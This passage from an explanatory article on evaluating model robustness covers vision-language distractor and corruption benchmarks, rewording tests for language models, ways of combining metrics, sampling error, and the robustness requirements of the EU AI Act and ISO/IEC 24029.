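| InternVL3.5-14B | 42.0% | 26.9% | 0.8 points | 5.2% | 85.0 |
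| Gemma 3 12B | 33.0% | 22.2% | 2.6 points | 24.2% | 101.1 |

Average loss and mean RCE rank the smallest Qwen model as the most robust because its accuracy rose slightly on damaged images, but this model gains little from the images even when they are undamaged. Mean corruption error, which here uses Molmo2-8B as its baseline, puts the 30B model well ahead. The 30B model loses about two points of accuracy but still answers roughly 39% of the questions about damaged images correctly, compared with 32% for the smallest model.

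RCE corrects for visual gain but becomes unstable when the gain is small. For Qwen3-VL-4B on MMMU-Pro, a single question changes a setting's RCE by 2.6 percentage points.

A small drop in accuracy can also hide inconsistent answers. On MMMU-Pro, low-severity changes lowered accuracy by only about 0.4 points, but on average they turned 2.2% of answers from right to wrong and 1.7% from wrong to right.

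### Clear images with irrelevant details

Extra details in a picture can mislead a model even when nothing is blurred. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tests this with Distract-Bench, which is built from questions in MathVision, MathVista and MMMU. An image generator added to each picture a true and plausible detail that was irrelevant to the question. People then checked every image and kept 506 whose correct answer hadn't changed.

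Sun and colleagues were especially interested in *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of steps before answering. They compared five such models with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from which developers had trained all five, and the "thinking" version of Qwen3-VL-8B with the ordinary one. They also tested GPT-4o and GPT-5, though OpenAI has released newer models since. Their metric, *relative robustness*, is the share of clean accuracy that a model keeps. (Taori and colleagues use the same term for a change in shifted accuracy.)

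| Model | Clean | With distractor | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0% | 73.7% | 92.1% |
| MMR1 (reasoning) | 83.4% | 75.3% | 90.3% |
| MM-Eureka (reasoning) | 81.6% | 71.9% | 88.1% |
| Vision-R1 (reasoning) | 77.1% | 66.0% | 85.6% |
| R1-OneVision (reasoning) | 71.9% | 61.3% | 85.2% |
| OpenVLThinker (reasoning) | 82.2% | 69.4% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.8% | 83.6% | 98.6% |
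| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 85.0% | 81.0% | 95.3% |
| GPT-4o | 76.7% | 69.2% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 78.1% | 95.6% |

With distractors, all six reasoning models kept a smaller share of their accuracy than the model they were compared with. Testing only ordinary corruptions, such as noise and blur, would not have revealed this weakness. On the same 506 questions, the reasoning models kept 1.3 points more of their accuracy on average under corruption, but 5.0 points less with distractors.

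Five of the six models were also less accurate in absolute terms once the distractors were present, so the choice of metric doesn't explain the result. MMR1 is the exception and would still be a better choice than Qwen2.5-VL. However, five of the six comparisons share one base model, so the evidence is narrower than it appears.

Sun and colleagues also looked for mentions of the distractor in the models' answers. GPT-5 mentioned it in 53.4% of its wrong answers and 9.1% of its right ones. This fits their view that models mistake the added detail for evidence, but doesn't prove it, because a model may also write longer answers that mention more of the picture when a question is hard.

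### Text from new sources

For language models, the closest equivalent to a new set of photographs is text from a different source. *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced BOSS, which covers five tasks, including judging the sentiment of a text and finding the answer to a question in a passage. Each task has one large ordinary dataset and three shifted ones, according to the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025). For sentiment, the ordinary dataset is Amazon reviews. One of the shifted datasets, Dynasent, contains examples that its makers collected to mislead existing models, so it resembles ImageNet-A more than a neutral sample.

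Yuan and colleagues found that small models fine-tuned for the task did significantly better than large language models on the ordinary sets when enough ordinary data was available. On the shifted sets, large models given a few examples in the prompt did better. The models named in the paper's code, text-davinci-003, gpt-3.5-turbo and LLaMA, are now several generations old.

As with image models trained on web data, the large models' advantage may come from having already seen text like the shifted sets.

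### The same question in other words

Changing the wording of a question can lower a model's score even when the subject and source stay the same. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, on questions reworded either by replacing words with synonyms or by rearranging sentences, for instance from active to passive. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average and rearrangement by 1.6.

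Damaged questions probably account for part of the first figure. In one example from Kostić and colleagues, the correct option "Hierarchy of needs", the name of Maslow's theory, became "Ladder of necessities", and "Expectancy-value" became "Anticipation-benefit". Someone who knows the theories might hesitate too. Larger models' scores fell more on MMLU, which Kostić and colleagues take as evidence that size doesn't guarantee robustness. But the smallest model started at only 13.3%, so its score had little room to fall.

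The models' ranking on MMLU hardly changed (Kendall's tau was 0.98 after synonym substitution). It changed more on AMEGA, a set of open-ended medical questions, where tau was 0.89. On MMLU, wording therefore affects estimates of accuracy more than the choice between models.

Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, gave each model about 20 rewordings of every problem. Their tool, BenchDrift, has one language model write them, a second discard any that change the answer, and a third grade the results. A problem counts towards the *worst* score only if the model gets the original and every rewording right, and towards the *best* score if it gets any of them right. They tested eight downloadable models of 7 to 34 billion parameters. These are four of them on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

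| Model | Worst | Original wording | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 38.0% | 94.8% | 99.0% |
| Phi-4 | 38.2% | 93.4% | 99.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8% | 82.6% | 97.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.8% | 48.4% | 91.2% |

The other four were Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, Granite-3.3-8B and Granite-34B-Code. Across all eight models and three benchmarks, the gap between worst and best averaged 74.7 points.

The gap between the best and worst scores is easy to misread because it grows with the number of rewordings. Adding rewordings tends to lower the worst score, just as longer stretches of video tend to lower worst-frame accuracy, and to raise the best score. Someone guessing among MMLU's four options would almost certainly get a question right at least once in 20 tries, so a high best score is poor evidence of hidden knowledge.

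Thakur and colleagues conclude that the strongest models depend most on wording, since they lose more from rewording than they gain. But a model that starts at 94.8% can gain at most 5.2 points, and the strongest models also tend to have the highest worst scores.

The results for single rewordings are more useful. Adding whitespace made 11.7% of correct answers wrong, while splitting a problem into a series of smaller questions made 48.9% wrong. The second figure may be too high. In one example, Phi-4 replied to a problem split this way that it didn't have enough information, and the part of the rewording printed in the paper has no measurements. If the rest had none either, that reply was correct. Thakur and colleagues haven't compared their automatic checks with human judgement, which they call the most important open question about their exact numbers.

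### Grading answers in words

A multiple-choice answer is easy to mark, but the same correct answer can take many forms when a model writes freely. *Exact match* accepts only the reference wording. *F1* gives partial credit for shared words by combining precision and recall:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

$P$ is the share of the answer's words that are in the reference, and $R$ is the share of the reference's words that are in the answer. If the reference is "Eiffel Tower" and the model writes "Eiffel Tower in Paris", exact match is 0 and F1 is 0.67. *Semantic answer similarity* uses a language model to compare meanings.

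The choice of metric affects how robust a model appears. Kostić and colleagues report that on SQuAD, where models find answers in Wikipedia passages, replacing words with synonyms lowered Llama 3.3 70B's exact-match score by 5.1 points, its F1 by 3.5 and its semantic similarity by 1.9. At least some of the exact-match loss may therefore come from answers that are worded differently but mean much the same thing.

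AMEGA has a language model check each longer answer against weighted criteria that physicians wrote. Such a judge's ratings also depend on its prompt. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared 50 judge prompts along six dimensions, such as the role they assign to the judge, and found no wording that consistently made different judges agree more.

Wan and Wang's judge checks meaning and format separately, and an answer must pass both. A correct but wordy answer can therefore count as a failure, although dropping the format rule hardly changed their main result. They reviewed 71 failures by hand, concentrating on doubtful ones, and confirmed 57 after settling disputes over synonyms, reference answers and format. When they reran all the failures of the two Qwen models, about 90% failed again, while fewer than 1% of matched correct answers became wrong.

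## Combining several shifts and metrics into one evaluation

Deployment exposes a model to more than one kind of shift, and robustness to one often doesn't carry over to another. Developers therefore need several shift-metric pairs, chosen to suit the intended use. ISO/IEC 24029-3, a draft standard on statistical tests of neural networks, sets out a procedure for this (ISO, 2025).

The developer starts by describing the *domain of use*, the range of inputs the system should handle. For a self-driving car, this means dividing the surroundings into weather, lighting and road conditions. The developer later uses records of real failures to add changes that nobody anticipated. The draft requires developers to set thresholds before testing, compare the results for each part of the domain with its own threshold, and test meaningful combinations of changes as well as single ones.

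### Pairs for a road-sign classifier

Bad weather and unfamiliar regions will affect a classifier that reads road signs from a car's camera. An attack is also plausible, since anyone can put a sticker on a sign. The usual L-infinity budget lets an attacker change every pixel by up to 8/255. That would require access to the car's image feed, so this budget is the wrong threat model unless the carmaker expects that kind of break-in.

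| Change | Attacker? | Test | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, rain, dusk, motion blur | No | Programmed corruptions, alone and in likely pairs, plus real photographs | Average accuracy in each condition |
| Regions missing from the training data | No | New photographs from several regions | Accuracy in the worst region |
| The car approaching a sign | No | Short video clips | Share of clips with every frame right |
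| Stickers or paint on a sign | Yes | Stickers optimised against this classifier, then printed and photographed | Robust accuracy |
| Something not on the developer's list | Unknown | A lens fault and a country that a separate team keeps secret | Same metrics, run once |

Average accuracy is a suitable metric for weather, but a single average over all driving would hide low accuracy in fog. If 2% of signs appear in fog, and the classifier reads 60% of those correctly and 98% of the rest, its overall accuracy is still 97.2%. Setting a separate minimum accuracy for fog would reveal the problem. For regions, worst-case accuracy matters even without an attacker, because a driver who lives in the worst region experiences that accuracy every day.

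Accuracy also weights all mistakes equally. Reading a stop sign as a priority sign is much more dangerous than confusing two similar speed limits, so the carmaker should report errors on the most important signs separately.

### Keeping some shifts hidden

A developer who can see a test will tune the model to it, even without training on it. Suppose somebody tries 20 versions of a classifier that are all equally good, and each measured score has an independent random error of one point. The best version will look about 1.9 points better than it really is. (On a shared test set the errors are partly the same, so the inflation is smaller.)

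Croce and colleagues warn that some attacks may also have overfitted to two public defences, because researchers had tested new attacks on them so often.

The hidden tests should include a kind of shift that the developer hasn't worked on, not just new images of a familiar one. If the developer changes the model in response to the results, the next evaluation needs new tests, because the old ones are no longer hidden. Outsiders can't check a test while it is secret, but the team that holds it can publish it after the evaluation.

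### Three rules, three winners

Suppose three models take an adversarial, a corruption and a natural-shift test, with these invented accuracies:

| Model | Adversarial | Corruption | Natural | Plain mean | Minimum | Mean, adversarial test counting half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65 | 70 | 45 | 60 | 45 | **61.25** |
| B | 10 | 90 | 89 | **63** | 10 | 49.75 |
| C | 50 | 60 | 55 | 55 | **50** | 53.75 |

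B wins on the plain mean, while A wins when the adversarial test gets half the weight and the other two tests get a quarter each. A overtakes B once the adversarial test's weight passes about 37%, slightly more than the third it gets in the plain mean. C wins on the minimum but can't win on any weighted mean.

*Vote'n'Rank* (2022), which applies voting theory to benchmarks, describes the corresponding choice in economics between maximising the sum of everyone's welfare and maximising the welfare of the worst-off person. It discusses whether a high score on one task can compensate for a low score on another. For road signs it often can't, because good accuracy in rain doesn't help a driver whose car misreads a stop sign with a sticker on it.

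However, the minimum depends on how hard the designer made each test. With a smaller perturbation budget, B might score 60 under attack and win on the minimum as well. Dividing each score by a baseline model's score, as mean corruption error does, makes the winner depend on the baseline instead.

Separate thresholds are easier to justify than weights. If a use requires 40% under attack, 60% under corruption and 50% on natural shifts, only C passes. If 45% is enough on natural shifts, A also passes and has the higher mean. The choice of thresholds still determines which model wins, but the developer can justify each one by the consequences of the model failing, which is difficult to do for a weight of 37%.

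### Averaging over attacks

In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, Carlini (2019) criticized the DEEPSEC benchmark for averaging over attacks, which would make sense only if attackers picked their methods at random.

Carlini worked out that an average robustness of 60% in DEEPSEC means an attacker fails 60% of the time when choosing attacks in two random steps. The attacker first picks a norm, choosing L-infinity 50% of the time, L2 45% of the time and L0, which counts changed values, 5% of the time. The attacker then picks a random attack designed for that norm. No real attacker would behave like this, so Carlini called the average "completely uninformative".

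On CIFAR-10, DEEPSEC gave a defence called NAT the highest average security. NAT had already proved less accurate than Madry and colleagues' adversarial training against stronger attacks, under every measure of distortion. Averaging explains only part of this discrepancy, because DEEPSEC also made its perturbations on undefended models and reused them on the defended ones, so none of the attacks targeted the defence under test. RobustBench reports results for attacks and corruptions on separate leaderboards.

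### Why diverse tests give fragile rankings

Some benchmarks combine rankings instead of scores. HELM, a large suite of tests for language models, uses the *win rate*, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins, averaged over the tests. B ranks above A by this rule because B wins four of its six comparisons and A wins three. Adding two weaker models, D (40, 50, 40) and E (30, 45, 35), reverses this order, although the scores of A and B stay the same. A beats both new models on every test, but B loses to both under attack, so A now has nine wins out of 12 and B has eight.

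Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, connect benchmarks that combine several tests to Arrow's theorem, a 1950 result about voting. By this theorem, no rule that can rank models from any possible set of test rankings can meet three reasonable conditions at once. If every test ranks one model above another, the overall ranking should too. No single test should always determine the overall ranking. The order of two models should depend only on how the tests rank those two.

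The theorem doesn't cover benchmarks that average scores, so Zhang and Hardt tested those experimentally. They calculated what would happen if some of a test's labels were random. Random labels shrink the gaps between models without changing their expected order, which amounts to giving the test less weight. In the example above, randomising half the labels in the corruption and natural tests would put A ahead of B.

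One study measured the diversity of seven benchmarks that each combine several tests, meaning how much the tests' rankings of models disagree, and searched for the label noise that changed each benchmark's overall ranking most. The correlation between diversity and the size of that change was 0.96. SuperGLUE, whose language tests are fairly similar, had a diversity of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the noise reversed the order of 12% of model pairs. OpenLLM, which mixes common sense, mathematics and science, had a diversity of 0.82, and the noise reversed 54% of pairs, about as many as a random reshuffle would. For 11 benchmarks that use win rates, the study searched for models to add instead of noise, and the correlation was 0.61.

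The 0.96 probably overstates the relationship, since the plots include two artificial extremes, one with identical tests and one with random scores. The noise was also extreme and could leave as few as 1% of a test's labels intact. With at least half of the labels intact, 13% of OpenLLM's pairs still switched.

Robustness tests often rank models differently, so a combined ranking will usually depend on the weight given to each test. Choosing tests that all give the same ranking would remove this dependence, but the extra tests would then add nothing.

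In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) look for conditions under which combining rankings does work. They use a majority vote, in which one model beats another if more metrics favour it. Such votes can produce cycles. On HELM's formal logic questions, for example, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and brevity. The researchers searched through sets of three accuracy and efficiency metrics and found cycles in 51 of 57 subjects.

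Circles can't occur if the rankings are *single-peaked*. This means the models can be lined up in one order so that, on each side of a metric's top model, the metric ranks models lower the further away they are. With three models, this means that at least one never comes last. The condition held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and metrics.

A, B and C each come last on one test, so they fail the condition. The vote still gives a clear order in this case, with B first, then A, then C. B comes first despite scoring 10% under attack, because a majority vote doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between scores.

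### One number or a profile

A single number lets a leaderboard rank models and helps a buyer choose one. If developers agree on the number, it also limits cherry-picking, because otherwise each can advertise the test on which its own model does best.

But a single number encourages developers to pursue the easiest gains. In a plain mean, a point of corruption accuracy counts the same as a point of robust accuracy, even if the second takes ten times the work. A developer who cared only about the mean might reasonably decide not to work on raising B's 10%. Zhang and Hardt make the same point about easy and hard tasks in general.

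A profile of separate scores with thresholds seems clearly better than a single combined score for choosing a model for a particular use. A public leaderboard can still show a combined score if it also shows the profile and how much the weights can change before a different model ranks first.

### Sampling error

If a model has accuracy $p$ on $n$ independently chosen images, the standard error of its score is about

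$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

An accuracy of 65% on 1,000 images has a standard error of 1.5 points, so the 95% range is about three points either way. With 1,000 separate images in each test, B's three-point lead over A on the plain mean has a standard error of about 1.0, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With 200 images per test, the standard error is 2.3 points, and the lead is only weak evidence that B is better.

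Benchmarks usually test two models on the same examples, so comparing their results example by example gives a more precise estimate of the difference. Suppose that out of 1,000 images, only the first model is right on 90 and only the second is right on 60. The first leads by three points, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{90+60}/1000$, or 1.2 points. If their accuracies are 81.5% and 78.5%, treating the scores as separate samples would give a standard error of 1.8 points, and the lead would not be significant at the 5% level.

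Corrupted copies of one image provide less information than the same number of different images. The 75 versions of one ImageNet-C photograph all show the same object, so they should be treated as one group when estimating error.

The lowest of several scores tends to understate the true worst-case accuracy, because taking the minimum favors scores that chance has lowered. If a sign classifier has a true accuracy of 80% in each of ten regions, and the developer tests it on 100 photographs from each, the lowest of the ten scores will be about 74% on average. Measuring rare failures also requires large samples. A classifier that makes no mistakes on 300 photographs of stop signs could still have a true error rate of about 1%.

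Randomness in the attack adds to the uncertainty, and DEEPSEC reported no error bars. Carlini ran DEEPSEC's version of FGSM, a simple one-step attack, 16 times. Its success rate averaged 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. With that much variation, two single runs would have to differ by about 19 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

### How many models a correlation needs

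When researchers ask whether one benchmark predicts another, the sample is the set of models, and more images don't make up for having few of them. These are approximate 95% ranges around a measured correlation of 0.6, from the standard formula for independent models:

| Models | Range for the true correlation |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.05 to 0.89 |
| 21 | 0.23 to 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.39 to 0.75 |
| 200 | 0.50 to 0.68 |

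A study needs about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 at the usual 5% significance level, and about 85 models to have the same chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3.

Laugros and colleagues used 21 models to test ImageNet-Syn2Nat, their benchmark for predicting robustness to natural shifts. Its correlation with ImageNet-R was 0.691, compared with 0.565 for ImageNet-C. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.37 to 0.86 and 0.18 to 0.80. Because both correlations come from the same models, this overlap doesn't rule out a real improvement, but showing one would require testing the difference directly. On ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-C had the higher correlation (0.857 against 0.794).

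Even these ranges are too narrow, because the models aren't independent. Eight of the 21 are versions of ResNet-50. A study of 50 models from five families may provide little more information than a study of a dozen unrelated models.

### What to disclose

The ISO draft requires developers to document and justify the domain of use, the thresholds and the choice of test data, including any program that selected or altered the data. A reader also needs the clean score on the same classes, the severities or perturbation budget, the scoring rule and the number of images used for each result, which is easy to overlook. For example, DEEPSEC reported success rates of 39% for one attack and 16.3% for another, but the first came from 134 images and the second from 1,000.

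For attacks, evaluators should report how many random starts the search used and whether anyone designed an attack for this particular defence. Results at several budgets help to expose mistakes. A larger budget still allows every smaller change, so the success rate should not fall as the budget grows. DEEPSEC listed a lower success rate at a budget of 0.6 than at 0.2, which meant something had gone wrong. For corruptions and natural shifts, evaluators should report what data the model was trained on and whether it adapted during the test. Anyone who combines scores should publish the weights, the number of model versions tried and the date the hidden tests were opened.

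### Article 15 and ISO/IEC 24029

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page sets no metric or threshold for robustness, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. Providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but the text includes no equivalent requirement for robustness.

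Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act covers errors and faults in one paragraph and adversarial examples in another, under cybersecurity. This division happens to suit the metrics, since errors and faults are mostly best measured by average performance and adversarial examples by worst-case performance. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) examines both provisions and aims to bring the legal terms closer to those of machine-learning research.

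These requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. It gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason. Vehicles have their own approval rules, so Article 15 may not apply directly to a carmaker's road-sign classifier.

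Companies that follow the planned European standards will be presumed to comply with the Act, according to StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*. The robustness standard is at an early stage. The German standards body DIN gives the project's start date as 4 August 2026 on its *AI trustworthiness framework* page. The cybersecurity standard is further along, and CEN-CENELEC's draft, *prEN 18282* (2026), has been out for comment since May.

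The ISO/IEC 24029 series has two published parts. ISO (2021) gives an overview of methods, and ISO (2023) covers formal methods, which try to prove that a network behaves as required. ISO lists the third part, on statistical methods, as still under development, and voting on the draft closed on 28 April 2026.

One of the draft's main methods counts a system as robust if its performance drops by less than a threshold the organisation chooses. An eight-point drop would therefore pass at a company with a ten-point threshold and fail at one with a five-point threshold.

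The draft's coverage of attacks is thin. It suggests measuring the misclassification rate at a fixed maximum perturbation, using methods such as FGSM or PGD, but doesn't recommend an attack adapted to the defence. A defence with misleading gradients, like k-winners-take-all, could do well on this test even if it isn't robust.

The draft's requirements are stricter after release. Developers must regularly collect new data that represents the system's actual use and test the system on it against the original thresholds, more often where the risk is higher.
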